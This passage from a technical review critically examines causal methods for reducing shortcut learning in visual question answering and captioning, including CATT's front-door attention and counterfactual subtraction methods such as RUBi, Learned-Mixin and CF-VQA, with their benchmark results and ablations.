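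They then switched off the spurious feature and tested the model on seven classes with known shortcuts. For each class, they compared photographs that really show it with photographs that show only the cue, such as graffiti on a wall, and measured the fraction of pairs in which the model gave the genuine photograph the higher score for that class. Guessing gives 0.5. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, an earlier method that analyses all the training images of each class, reached 0.917.

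This correction requires no context splits or retraining, and the researchers needed only one photograph per class to find the feature. Someone still has to recognise that graffiti doesn't define a freight car, and a developer needs the same kind of outside knowledge to choose good splits. The researchers also picked classes whose shortcuts were already known, so the result doesn't show how many unknown shortcuts the method would find.

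## Causal attention for visual question answering

In visual question answering, the question determines which part of a photograph counts as background. A tennis racket is irrelevant to whether the player is a man or a woman, but it is the answer if someone asks what the player is holding. A developer therefore can't sort the photographs into contexts once and use the same splits for every question. Front-door adjustment avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to record the confounder. In 2021 Yang and colleagues built it into an attention module called CATT, short for causal attention. CATT has little in common with CaaM, the similarly named module by Wang and colleagues, and uses no splits or invariance penalty.

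### Two attentions instead of one

The front-door formula contains two averages. One is over the evidence *z* that a model might select from the current input *x*, and the other is over every input *x′* that could have occurred:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | z, x′)

Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary attention computes only the first average. CATT keeps that attention, which they call in-sample attention, and adds a second one that computes the other average.

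In-sample attention returns the usual sum of the values *vᵢ* of the regions in the current photograph, each multiplied by its attention weight *aᵢ*:

*ẑ* = Σᵢ *aᵢ vᵢ*

Cross-sample attention does the same with a query *q′* and the entries *dₘ* of a dictionary that stands for the rest of the training set:

*x̂* = Σₘ *bₘ dₘ*, with *bₘ* = exp(*q′* · *dₘ*) / Σₙ exp(*q′* · *dₙ*)

To build the dictionary, Yang and colleagues collect the features of all the regions an object detector found in the training photographs. The K-means algorithm groups similar features into 500 clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes an entry. They use 1,000 entries for UpDn. Training then adjusts the entries along with the rest of the network, so they gradually stop being averages of real regions' features.

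The module concatenates *ẑ* and *x̂* and passes them to the predictor. In models with many attention layers, such as LXMERT, each layer contains both attentions, but only the first layer uses the dictionary directly. These models also have a second dictionary, for words, and the two attentions in a layer share weights so that their outputs remain comparable.

Image captions show the intended benefit most clearly. Training captions mention men with snowboards so often that a model can generate "man" from the snowboard alone. Cross-sample attention is supposed to combine the region showing the person with objects from other photographs, such as a bike, a mirror or a brush. The snowboard would then no longer reliably predict "man", and the model would have to use the region showing the person.

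### Moving the averages inside the network

Computing the front-door formula exactly would be very slow, because with 36 regions and 500 dictionary entries the predictor would have to run 18,000 times for each question. CATT uses two approximations so that the predictor runs only once.

The first is the normalised weighted geometric mean. If *g*(*z*, *x′*) stands for the scores that the predictor gives to the answers, softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The exact formula averages the probabilities, whereas the approximation averages the scores first and then applies softmax:

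average of softmax[*g*(*z*, *x′*)] ≈ softmax[average of *g*(*z*, *x′*)]

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, because softmax uses exponentials and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The two sides can differ noticeably. Suppose the probability of "female" is 98% when a piece of evidence is combined with one photograph and 50% when it is combined with another, equally likely photograph. The ordinary average is 74%. The odds are 49 to 1 and 1 to 1, so their geometric mean is 7 to 1, or a probability of 87.5%.

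The second approximation averages the inputs instead of the scores:

P(y | do(x)) ≈ softmax[*g*(*ẑ*, *x̂*)]

This step is exact if *g* is linear, a condition that Yang and colleagues do not mention in their derivation. They also do not measure the error, which could be large because their larger models put many non-linear layers between the first attention and the answer. The shortcut has still remained popular. *Bridge* (2026), a method for making vision models work in new domains, also uses the geometric mean and reduces front-door adjustment to estimating two averages.

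### Following one question

In one of the paper's examples, UpDn answers the question "What is gender of the players?" with "male", while UpDn with CATT correctly answers "female". The calculation below uses invented numbers and the dot-product formula, although UpDn computes its scores slightly differently.

Suppose the detector finds two regions, a player and a racket. The network turns the question into a query whose dot products with the player and the racket are 0 and 1, respectively. In-sample attention gives the player a weight of 0.27 and the racket 0.73, so *ẑ* contains mostly information about the racket.

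The same query is then applied to the dictionary. If the dictionary had only three entries, for people, rackets and grass, and their dot products with the query were 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sum of the weighted entries is *x̂*. The predictor receives both vectors and scores all the candidate answers. Training uses the error on the correct answer to update the predictor, both attentions and the dictionary.

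### Results on VQA v2

Yang and colleagues added CATT to UpDn, to a transformer without large-scale pre-training, and to LXMERT. The table gives accuracy in percent on the test-standard split of VQA v2, whose answers are not public.

| | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 81.82 | 44.21 | 56.05 | 65.67 |
| UpDn with CATT | 83.42 | 48.96 | 57.30 | 67.26 |
| Transformer | 86.25 | 50.70 | 59.90 | 69.82 |
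| Transformer with CATT | 87.40 | 53.45 | 61.30 | 71.27 |
| LXMERT | 88.17 | 52.63 | 62.73 | 72.18 |
| LXMERT with CATT | 88.60 | 55.48 | 63.39 | 73.04 |

All three models improved on every type of question. The LXMERT baseline is the researchers' own run of the released code. Measured against the published score of 72.54%, the gain would be 0.50 points instead of 0.86. LXMERT with CATT also slightly outperformed UNITER (72.91%), which was pre-trained on 4.2 million images, compared with 180,000 for LXMERT.

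Performance improved most on number questions. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of better attention, since a model can't count objects it doesn't attend to. That is plausible, but "2" is also a very common answer, and a model can score higher on this test by guessing it. Erasing one of the counted objects, as Agarwal and colleagues did, would show whether the models count better.

Gains of this size are common on VQA v2 without any causal adjustment. *Causality is all you need* (2023) lists the published CATT score of 71.27% alongside those of other transformers, including 71.56% for MMNAS, which searches automatically for a good architecture, and 72.93% for TRAR. The paper's own method, which combines front-door, back-door and unadjusted blocks, scored 75.47%, but it used image features from BLIP-2, a newer pre-trained model, so the comparison is weak evidence that the blocks help.

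### Bias in captions

The captioning results are better evidence about shortcuts because they measure specific mistakes. CHAIRs is the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the photograph. CATT lowered it from 12.1 to 9.7 for the transformer and from 13.5 to 10.7 for UpDn. The transformer's accuracy on gender words rose from 82% to 92%, on attributes from 47% to 56%, and on actions from 55% to 64%.

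Some of the captions also changed as the theory predicts. For one photograph, the plain transformer's caption described a group of people riding a horse, and the caption from the version with CATT described a horse-drawn carriage. Such examples are easy to pick after the fact, though, and the averages have a weakness too, because a captioner that recognises objects better will hallucinate less whatever the reason. CATT raised the transformer's CIDEr-D score, which measures similarity to captions written by people, from 128.5 to 131.7. Another captioner, M2Transformer, scored 131.2 without a causal module. If its captions contained about as many hallucinated objects as CATT's, general quality would be the simpler explanation, but Yang and colleagues report bias measures only for their own models and the two baselines.

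### Where the module departs from the formula

In the front-door formula, the weights P(*x′*) are the same for every question and photograph. If cross-sample attention followed the formula, it would not need a query, because it would only average the dictionary entries, weighted by how common each one is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this would produce the same vector for every input. They add the query to avoid that, and say that it can also be seen as a way to increase the model's "representation power".

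This choice implies that any gain CATT makes over ordinary attention must come from letting the second vector vary with the input, which the formula does not include. The paper does not discuss this consequence. A predictor that always receives the same extra vector can make exactly the same predictions as one that receives none, because it can store the effect of a constant in its weights. Under the approximation, a version of CATT that followed the formula would therefore be ordinary attention.

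In UpDn, both attentions use the question as their query, so *x̂* is the same for every photograph that comes with a given question, whether the players are men or women. In the worked example, the predictor therefore receives a second representation of the question, which could even strengthen the language prior, rather than the racket combined with varying objects from other photographs. In the transformer and LXMERT, the query also depends on the current photograph, and attention can select the dictionary entries that resemble it most, which is nearly the opposite of averaging over unrelated photographs.

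Another problem is that no label exists for the evidence from one photograph combined with a different photograph, because, as explained for other networks, a mediator computed from the input breaks positivity. CATT trains on the label of the current photograph, with the usual loss. Since *ẑ* and *x̂* both come from the current input, the network minimizes its error by estimating P(y | x) as well as it can, which is the quantity that CATT is meant to replace. If 90% of the players with rackets in the training data are men, answering "male" for a player whose face is blurred still reduces the error.

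Another front-door method creates the missing combinations. *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (2022) uses style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another, to estimate the label for one image's content together with another input. This gives the network actual pictures to learn from, but it can help only if the spurious cue is part of the style, since style transfer would not replace one object with another, such as a racket with a brush.

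CATT could still reduce shortcuts. Its dictionary may keep a network from relying too heavily on one region, or the shared weights may regularise the network's attention. But the front-door formula can't guarantee such an effect, so the evidence for CATT has to come from experiments.

### The ablation and the missing control

Yang and colleagues tested versions of the module on their own validation data. The table shows VQA accuracy in percent and CIDEr-D scores for captions.

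| | Transformer, VQA | LXMERT, VQA | Transformer, captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CATT | 66.29 | 69.52 | 128.5 |
| Dictionary with random starting values | 66.56 | 69.81 | 129.8 |
| Separate weights for the two attentions | 66.94 | 70.05 | 130.6 |
| 100 K-means entries | 67.02 | 70.12 | 131.1 |
| 500 K-means entries (full module) | 67.33 | 70.40 | 131.7 |

With random starting values, the transformer kept about a quarter of its gain on VQA (0.27 of 1.04 points), LXMERT kept a third, and captioning kept about 40%. The random version has as many parameters as the full one, so the number of parameters can't explain most of the improvement. The version with separate weights supports the same conclusion, since it has more parameters than the full module but lower accuracy.

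This still leaves explanations unrelated to confounding. The K-means dictionary summarizes what photographs contain, and a network may benefit from that summary just as it benefits from pre-trained features. The random dictionary also changes during training, so it is not a pure noise control. Larger dictionaries help a little, but they both add capacity and approximate the training set more finely, so either could explain the gain.

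A proper test would add an ordinary attention module with the same number of layers and parameters. It would also compare two frozen dictionaries, one of K-means centres and one of random numbers. Yang and colleagues report neither test, nor the variation between training runs, so it is hard to know whether the 0.27 points are more than chance. A test on data with changed answers would be even more useful, because CATT should help more there than on VQA v2 if it removes confounding, whereas extra capacity might not.

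### A comparison with ordinary attention

A 2025 method provides part of the missing control. In *When Open-Vocabulary Visual Question Answering Meets Causal Adapter*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues study answers that a model has never seen in training. They pool the data from VQA v2 and set aside for testing every question whose answer occurs fewer than 30 times. This gives 9,594 test questions with 386 "novel" answers, alongside 52,252 with familiar ones.

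The method starts from VL-T5 or VL-BART, two pre-trained models that write their answers instead of choosing from a list. It freezes the model and trains only a three-layer adapter between the encoder and decoder. The adapter uses the same two types of attention as CATT, with a K-means dictionary of 100 entries. The comparison model has a trained three-layer adapter with ordinary attention. Scores are accuracies in percent.

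| | VL-T5, familiar | VL-T5, novel | VL-BART, familiar | VL-BART, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without an adapter | 60.37 | 28.29 | 59.38 | 26.85 |
| Ordinary adapter | 69.44 | 25.75 | 67.96 | 25.18 |
| Causal adapter | 69.12 | 30.15 | 68.53 | 28.48 |
| Causal adapter with transfer loss | 69.40 | 32.69 | 68.79 | 31.24 |

Both adapters improved accuracy on familiar answers by about nine points. The ordinary adapter lowered accuracy on novel answers, while the causal one raised it and ended up 4.4 points ahead with VL-T5 and 3.3 points ahead with VL-BART. The last row includes an extra loss based on pre-training tasks, such as matching images to captions, so its result shouldn't be attributed to the attention.

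This is the strongest published evidence for the CATT design. Both tests use the same trained model, and avoiding common answers would not help it find the correct rare answer among thousands. But the comparison doesn't establish why the adapter works, because its dictionary adds information from the training images that the ordinary adapter lacks. Random starting values again gave worse results than K-means, which is consistent with the dictionary acting as either a useful memory or a causal adjustment. The pattern of gains also differs from CATT's. With VL-T5, the complete method raised accuracy on novel "other" answers from 28.93% to 34.54%, but on novel number answers only from 5.48% to 5.68%.

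Novel answers are also a particular kind of shift, which tests whether a model keeps its knowledge of rare answers while learning common ones. A model could do well on this test and still answer "tennis" whenever it detects a racket.

### Front-door modules for video questions

*Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2022) presents CMCIR, a method for answering questions about short videos rather than photographs. CMCIR applies front-door adjustment to the video, as CATT does, with a dictionary of 512 cluster centres, and back-door adjustment to the question. A parser extracts the question's subject, action and object, and CMCIR treats these phrases and the whole question as the confounder, weighted by how often they occur in the dataset.

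CMCIR scored 43.7% on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about ten-second clips, and the best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.0%. Most of that lead comes from newer image and motion features, since CMCIR scored 40.3% with older features like those of the earlier method. On MSRVTT-QA, a similar but larger dataset, it scored 38.9% with the new features and 37.0% with the old ones, compared with 37.6% for the best earlier method.

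The ablation gives a better estimate of the adjustments' effect because the features stay the same. Removing both adjustments lowered accuracy from 38.58% to 37.42% on SUTD-TrafficQA, which asks about traffic scenes and accidents, from 43.7% to 42.0% on MSVD-QA, and from 38.9% to 38.0% on MSRVTT-QA. Using front-door adjustment alone raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points over using neither. Removing an adjustment also removes its layers, so these small differences may partly reflect model capacity.

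Liu, Li and Lin also inserted the two adjustments into three older models, and accuracy on MSVD-QA rose by more than six points for each. The baseline for one of them, HCRN, is the score from its original publication. If the new version used newer features, those features could account for much of the gain, as they did for CMCIR. The researchers assume that their datasets contain spurious correlations and treat higher accuracy as evidence that their method reduces them. They admit that measuring such correlations is still an unsolved problem.

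In *Knowledge Proxy Intervention for Deconfounded Video Question Answering*, Li, Niu and Zhang describe an existing model that mistook a kangaroo in an office for a cat because kangaroos are rarely indoors. Their method, KPI, takes its mediator from outside the video, using facts from two public knowledge graphs, such as that kangaroos can jump. Three dictionaries of cluster centres represent other videos, other questions and other combinations of the two.

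KPI raised the accuracy of HGA, a graph-based video model, from 36.7% to 41.2% on MSVD-QA. With the facts removed and all three dictionaries kept, accuracy fell to 36.8%. The dictionaries alone also added only 0.1 or 0.2 points with another model and on another dataset. Removing one dictionary while keeping the facts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

Li, Niu and Zhang attribute the drop to the mediator's central role in front-door adjustment. A simpler explanation is that a model answers more questions correctly when it can use a knowledge graph. Removing all three dictionaries while keeping the facts would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test. The result is discouraging for CATT, which has no outside knowledge, because it is the nearest thing to a test of cross-sample averages alone.

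### A front-door module for medical images

Medical datasets are small, and some diseases appear in them far more often than others. In one example from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), the training data contain many patients with infiltration in the lower right lung. A model asked to locate a pleural effusion, which looks similar, then points to the lower right lung even though the fluid is on the left. The researchers start with a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model, LLaMA, and add one mediator for the image and one for the question. A separate module writes extra questions and answers about the image and includes them in the prompt.

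The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered 90.2% of questions on SLAKE, a set of medical images with questions, and 82.0% on VQA-RAD, which covers radiology. The best earlier results in the comparison were 88.0% and 81.6%. Unlike most papers on front-door adjustment, this one tests whether the gain comes from the adjustment or from the added layers.

| | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
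| Extra prompts only | 81.2 | 78.5 |
| With mediators, without the front-door step | 87.4 | 79.8 |
| With mediators and the front-door step | 90.2 | 82.0 |

Xu and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the improvement is "almost entirely due to the causal inference process". On SLAKE, the mediators account for 6.2 of the 9.0 points gained, and the researchers describe building them as essentially a way of combining features. On VQA-RAD, the front-door step accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points, but the test has only 451 questions, so 2.2 points correspond to about ten answers.

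This step is also doubtful as a front-door adjustment. The formula averages over other images and questions, but Xu and colleagues replace that average with the features of the current image and question. Their module then combines these features with the mediators through further attention layers. It uses no dictionary or sample from other patients, so it lacks even the rough substitute that CATT has for the second average.

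### Changed answers and replication

Yang and colleagues evaluated CATT for VQA only on in-distribution tests, using VQA v2 and GQA. They did not use VQA-CP or any other test for language priors, and none of the later front-door papers reports such a test of CATT itself. *Causality is all you need* reprints CATT's scores without rerunning the model. No independent replication was found, though one may exist.

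Other causal methods show that such tests are feasible. Nguyen and Okazaki (2023), in *Causal Reasoning through Two Layers of Cognition for Improving Generalization*, divide parts of a VQA model into small specialised networks and train the model to select one to interpret the input and one to answer. They kept the total parameter count at or below the baseline's and report the variation in their scores. With the better of two baselines, accuracy rose by 6.8 points to 67.9% on VQA-CP and from 64.3% to 67.5% on VQA v2. They did not compare their method with CATT. VQA-CP has the flaws described earlier, but the gain on VQA v2 makes it unlikely that the model was only inverting the usual answers.

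A developer considering CATT could run the missing test fairly easily, since the code is public. They would only need to train UpDn on VQA v2 with and without the module, several times each, and compare the gains on the easy questions in VQA-CE with those on the counterexamples.

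## Subtracting what the question alone predicts

Causal attention changes how a model gathers evidence from a photograph. Other methods target the language prior directly by training a second model that receives only the question, then using its predictions to estimate how much of an answer comes from the wording.

### Training beside a question-only model

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, attached a question-only branch to an ordinary VQA model during training. For each candidate answer, the branch produces a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, which multiplies the main model's score:

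masked score = *z_k* × σ(*z_q*)

Here *z_k* is the main model's score from the question and image together, *z_q* is the branch's score from the question alone, and σ is the sigmoid function. The training loss depends on the masked scores. In the paper's example, the question asks for the colour of a banana, and the mask favours "yellow". For a yellow banana, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. For a green banana, the probability of the right answer drops from 0.50 to 0.30, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The mask therefore increases the green banana's loss from about three times the yellow one's to twenty times, so training concentrates on the example that can't be answered from the question alone.

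A separate loss trains the branch to predict the answer by itself. This loss doesn't update the question encoder that the branch shares with the main model, since updating it could teach the main model the prior. Without the separate loss, UpDn's VQA-CP accuracy under RUBi fell from 44.23% to 39.47%, about the same as with no correction. After training, the developer deletes the branch and uses *z_k* alone.

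With S-MRL, a simple VQA model that Cadene and colleagues built as a baseline, RUBi raised VQA-CP accuracy from 38.46% to 47.11%. Resampling the training questions so that all answers were equally common within each question type achieved about two fifths of that gain, reaching 42.11%. Cadene and colleagues also trained models on the original VQA dataset and compared the models' attention with the regions that people had marked as relevant. RUBi hardly changed the rank correlation between the two, which rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for S-MRL and fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn.

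Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combined probabilities instead of scores. Their bias-only model knows only which of the 65 question types a question belongs to. If it gives an answer the probability *b*, and the main model gives it *p*, training uses

combined probability ∝ *p* × *b*^*g*

With *g* fixed at 1, this is the "bias product". If the bias-only model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 and "green" 0.1, the combination gets yellow bananas right without help from the main model. For a green banana, the main model has to favour "green" over "yellow" by more than 8 to 1. The main model therefore learns mostly from exceptions and gains little by repeating the prior.

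Multiplying probabilities like this is justified if, given the correct answer, the biased cue is independent of everything else in the input. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't. They used pairs of sentences with three possible labels and added a token that usually revealed the label, plus a second token that showed whether the first was random. When the first token was random, an unbiased model would assign a probability of 33.3% to the label it indicated. The bias product assigned it 22.5% on average, because the main model had learned to counteract the bias-only model by lowering that label's probability.

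Learned-Mixin solves this by letting the main model compute *g* for each item. In the same test, *g* was close to zero when the cue was random and about 1.9 otherwise. The average probability was 34.5%. But *g* can also shrink towards zero when the cue is useful, and the main model then learns the prior itself. An extra penalty on the entropy of the bias term discourages this by favouring a sharply peaked *b*^*g*.

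On VQA-CP, the plain model scored 39.18%, the bias product 39.93%, Learned-Mixin 48.69%, and Learned-Mixin with the penalty 52.05%. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's weight on the test set, which they call an important caveat. They also note that methods like theirs effectively reduce the amount of training data, because the main model learns little from items that the bias-only model already gets right.

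### Total, direct and indirect effects

RUBi and Learned-Mixin discard the question-only model after training. Niu and colleagues object that this also discards useful context, such as the fact that "what color" calls for a colour. Their method, counterfactual VQA (CF-VQA), keeps the question-only model and subtracts its influence at test time.

Their causal graph has three arrows into the answer: from the question, from the image, and from the knowledge that the model extracts from both. The network has a branch for each, which gives every candidate answer a score (*z_q*, *z_v* and *z_k*). A fusion function *h* merges these into one score, *Z*(*q*, *v*, *k*). An asterisk marks an input that is missing. For each answer, the effects are:

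- Total effect: *Z*(*q*, *v*, *k*) − *Z*(*q\**, *v\**, *k\**). This is how much the question and image raise the answer's score, compared with having neither.
- Natural direct effect of the question: *Z*(*q*, *v\**, *k\**) − *Z*(*q\**, *v\**, *k\**). This is how much the question raises the score when the image and the combined knowledge are missing.
- Total indirect effect: the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which equals *Z*(*q*, *v*, *k*) − *Z*(*q*, *v\**, *k\**).

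The term *Z*(*q*, *v\**, *k\**) is counterfactual because the question reaches the answer directly but is absent from the combined knowledge. Nobody could arrange this for a human reader, but in a network with separate branches it only requires replacing two of the scores.

Niu and colleagues tried two fusion functions:

sum: *h* = log σ(*z_q* + *z_v* + *z_k*)

harmonic: *h* = log [*m* / (1 + *m*)], where *m* = σ(*z_q*) σ(*z_v*) σ(*z_k*)

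A network can't process an empty input, so a learned constant *c* replaces the score of any branch whose input is missing. The constant is the same for every answer, which amounts to guessing that all answers are equally likely.

Training minimises three cross-entropy losses, one each for the fused score, the question score and the image score. A fourth loss adjusts only *c*. It brings the answer probabilities with missing inputs close to those with full inputs, so that neither term dominates the subtraction:

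loss for *c* = −(1/*n*) Σₐ P(*a* | *q*, *v*, *k*) log P(*a* | *q*, *v\**, *k\**)

where *n* is the number of candidate answers. At test time, the model returns the answer with the largest total indirect effect. With the sum function, this is

log σ(*z_q* + *z_v* + *z_k*) − log σ(*z_q* + 2*c*)

The correction needs no second training run, and multimodal language models can use a similar contrast while generating text.

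### Two bananas

The scores below are invented and use the sum function with *c* = 0. The question is "What color is the banana?" and the question-only branch favours "yellow". In the first photograph the banana is green. In the second it is yellow, but poor light weakens the evidence for its colour.

| | *z_q* | *z_v* | *z_k* | Before subtraction | Question alone | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
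| Green banana: "yellow" | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| Green banana: "green" | −2 | 1 | 3 | −0.13 | −2.13 | 2.00 |
| Green banana: "white" | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2.13 | −2.13 | 0.00 |
| Yellow banana: "yellow" | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| Yellow banana: "green" | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1.31 | −2.13 | 0.81 |
| Yellow banana: "white" | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2.13 | −2.13 | 0.00 |

For the green banana, "yellow" narrowly leads before the subtraction, and "green" leads by a wide margin after it. For the yellow banana, the subtraction turns a right answer into a wrong one. The prior was correct here, and the combined branch alone would also have given the right answer, since it favoured "yellow" by 2 to 1.

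This happens because log σ(*x*) flattens as *x* grows, so the same evidence adds less to a score that is already high. When the evidence for an answer, *z_v* + *z_k*, is above 2*c*, a higher question score makes the difference smaller. If two answers have equal evidence above 2*c*, the sum version therefore picks the one that the question makes less likely. This is a milder form of the inverted guessing that scores well on the VQA-CP test.

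The harmonic function is gentler because the question score almost cancels out, and what remains can lower an answer's result by at most log 2, or 0.69. With the scores in the table, it gives the right answer for both photographs. "Green" leads by 0.97 to 0.30 for the first, and "yellow" by 0.44 to 0.37 for the second.

### Results by answer type

The first table shows accuracy in percent for methods applied to UpDn.

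| | UpDn | Learned-Mixin | Learned-Mixin with penalty | CF-VQA, harmonic | CF-VQA, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP, all | 39.74 | 48.78 | 52.01 | 49.74 | 53.55 |
| Yes/no | 42.27 | 72.78 | 72.58 | 74.81 | 91.15 |
| Number | 11.93 | 14.61 | 31.12 | 18.46 | 13.03 |
| Other | 46.05 | 45.58 | 46.97 | 45.19 | 44.97 |
| VQA v2, all | 63.48 | 63.26 | 56.35 | 63.73 | 63.54 |
| Yes/no | 81.18 | 81.16 | 65.06 | 82.15 | 82.51 |
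| Number | 42.14 | 42.22 | 37.63 | 44.29 | 43.96 |
| Other | 55.66 | 55.22 | 54.69 | 54.86 | 54.30 |

The second covers S-MRL. The VQA v2 scores for the plain model and RUBi come from reruns by Niu and Zhang (2021) in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*.

| | S-MRL | RUBi | CF-VQA, harmonic | CF-VQA, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP, all | 38.46 | 47.11 | 51.27 | 55.05 |
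| Yes/no | 42.85 | 68.65 | 77.80 | 90.61 |
| Number | 12.81 | 20.28 | 20.64 | 21.50 |
| Other | 43.20 | 43.18 | 45.76 | 45.61 |
| VQA v2, all | 63.12 | 61.16 | 62.49 | 60.94 |
| Yes/no | 81.83 | 81.97 | 81.19 | 81.13 |
| Number | 45.95 | 44.86 | 44.64 | 43.86 |
| Other | 53.43 | 49.65 | 52.98 | 50.11 |

With UpDn and the sum function, CF-VQA's entire gain on VQA-CP comes from yes/no questions. Niu and colleagues take the stable VQA v2 scores as evidence that the method doesn't over-correct. But they retrained on VQA v2 before testing on it, so this check can easily miss over-correction.

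Their supplement contains a better check, using 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set. On these, S-MRL with the sum function got 66.24% of yes/no questions right, compared with 90.61% on the shifted test. A model that ignored the prior should do about equally well on both, so the sum version is clearly biased against the answers the prior favors. Its 66.24% is also lower than the 70.10% that Teney and colleagues got on such questions by guessing from the training counts, without any image.

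The harmonic version looks much better on this check. With UpDn, it scored 79.09% on held-out yes/no questions and 74.81% on shifted ones. Its overall held-out accuracy was 65.47%, slightly above the 64.73% that Teney and colleagues reported for plain UpDn, and its VQA-CP score was ten points higher than the plain model's. The harmonic version's result is therefore stronger, even though the sum version scores higher on VQA-CP.

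### Fusion and the constant

Niu and colleagues also tested their trained models with the combined branch alone, to separate the effect of training from that of the subtraction. Their own run of plain UpDn scored 37.69% on VQA-CP. Training with the extra branches raised this to 47.97% with the harmonic function, and the subtraction added another 1.8 points. With the sum function, training raised it to 47.29% and the subtraction added 6.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training beside the question-only branch, as in RUBi and Learned-Mixin. The image-only branch made little difference. Without it, UpDn with the sum function still scored 53.55%, and S-MRL fell from 55.05% to 54.52%.

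The choice of constant matters far more. With the sum function and S-MRL, a single value of *c* for all answers gave 55.05%. Values that followed the answer frequencies in the training set gave 38.06%, and separate unconstrained values for each answer gave 27.52%, well below the plain model. Niu and colleagues suggest that a uniform guess gives a safer estimate of the direct effect. Whether the method works can therefore depend on how a missing input is represented, which the definitions of the effects leave open.

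*c* also controls how strong the subtraction is. If *c* is very high, log σ(*z_q* + 2*c*) is close to zero for every answer, so almost nothing is subtracted. If *c* is very low, the term approaches *z_q* + 2*c*, which differs between answers by the full difference in their question scores, so the subtraction is strongest. According to the supplement, a very low *c* also leaves the bias in place because the term tends to minus infinity for every answer, but this overlooks the differences that remain between answers. A developer who finds that CF-VQA over-corrects could try raising *c*.

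### RUBi as a special case

RUBi's graph has no direct arrow from image to answer, and its fusion function is *z_k* × σ(*z_q*). Blocking the question's direct route gives the natural indirect effect:

*Z*(*q\**, *k*) − *Z*(*q\**, *k\**) = (*z_k* − *c*) × σ(*c*)

Since *c* is the same for every answer, this ranks the answers exactly as *z_k* does. Deleting the question-only branch after training, as RUBi does, is therefore the same as choosing the answer with the largest natural indirect effect. The total indirect effect keeps the question present in both terms:

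*Z*(*q*, *k*) − *Z*(*q*, *k\**) = (*z_k* − *c*) × σ(*z_q*)

Niu and colleagues made this change to RUBi by editing a few lines of code and adding the constant. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 47.11% to 54.69%. It rose from 68.65% to 89.90% on yes/no questions and from 20.28% to 32.39% on number questions, but fell from 43.18% to 42.01% on "other" questions. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 61.16% to 60.53%.

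In this formula, a higher question score raises the result of any answer whose *z_k* is above *c*, but with the sum function it lowers the result of a well-supported answer. Both formulas fit the causal definition of a total indirect effect, so the fusion function determines whether the model keeps useful context.

Learned-Mixin also ranks answers by the natural indirect effect. Switching it to the total indirect effect could add more than eight points on VQA-CP with the best value of the constant *c*, but minimizing the loss for *c* did not produce that value.

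### When the prior was useful

Niu and colleagues defend the subtraction with examples in which it preserves context. When asked "Is this room large or small?", RUBi answered "yes" and CF-VQA answered "small". They also report that CF-VQA sometimes gives answers that are too broad, such as "vegetables" for peas, and that it can still ignore the image. They describe number questions as an open problem.

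A more basic limit is that the prior is often right, so subtracting it removes real information when the test data resemble the training data. Niu and Zhang, two of the researchers behind CF-VQA, acknowledge that many such methods assume the training and test distributions to be "very different or even reversed". They found that the subtraction raised CF-VQA's accuracy from 37.10% to 55.05% on VQA-CP but lowered it from 63.22% to 60.94% on VQA v2. The benefit may disappear under a milder shift. On GQA-OOD, which tests rare answers without reversing the distribution, RUBi and Learned-Mixin both made UpDn worse.

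Their remedy, introspective distillation, trains an ordinary VQA model on a blend of the correct label and CF-VQA's subtracted predictions. The weight of the label is

*L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

where *L*₁ is CF-VQA's loss on the item before the subtraction and *L*₂ its loss after it. If the prior makes an item easy, *L*₁ is small and the new model learns mainly from the subtracted prediction. If the subtracted prediction fits the correct answer better than the original one, *L*₂ is the smaller loss and the label counts for more.

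With S-MRL, this raised VQA v2 accuracy from 60.94% to 63.40%, slightly above the plain model, and left VQA-CP accuracy almost unchanged at 55.17%. But accuracy on yes/no questions held out from VQA-CP rose only from 66.24% to 66.81%, so the new model had kept the earlier model's bias against the prior. The method worked better for Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty, raising held-out yes/no accuracy from 67.17% to 77.33%, while VQA-CP accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

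### Subtracting more than one bias

DCCE, by Song and colleagues, subtracts the influence of the question's content and the influence of its type separately, because they argue that a single branch would confuse the two. The table shows accuracy in percent with UpDn.

| | VQA-CP, all | VQA-CP, number | VQA v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 39.74 | 11.93 | 63.48 | 81.18 |
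| Question content (CF-VQA) | 53.55 | 13.03 | 63.54 | 82.51 |
| Question type | 58.93 | 51.05 | 49.96 | 51.52 |
| Both | 59.12 | 45.74 | 61.01 | 77.99 |

Subtracting the question type alone gives almost the full VQA-CP score, which is unsurprising because VQA-CP's designers used the question type to split the data. On VQA v2, the same correction reduces yes/no accuracy to about chance. Song and colleagues attribute the higher VQA v2 scores of uncorrected models to memorised bias, but memorised bias can't explain a 30-point fall on a balanced dataset. Using both branches avoids most of this loss.

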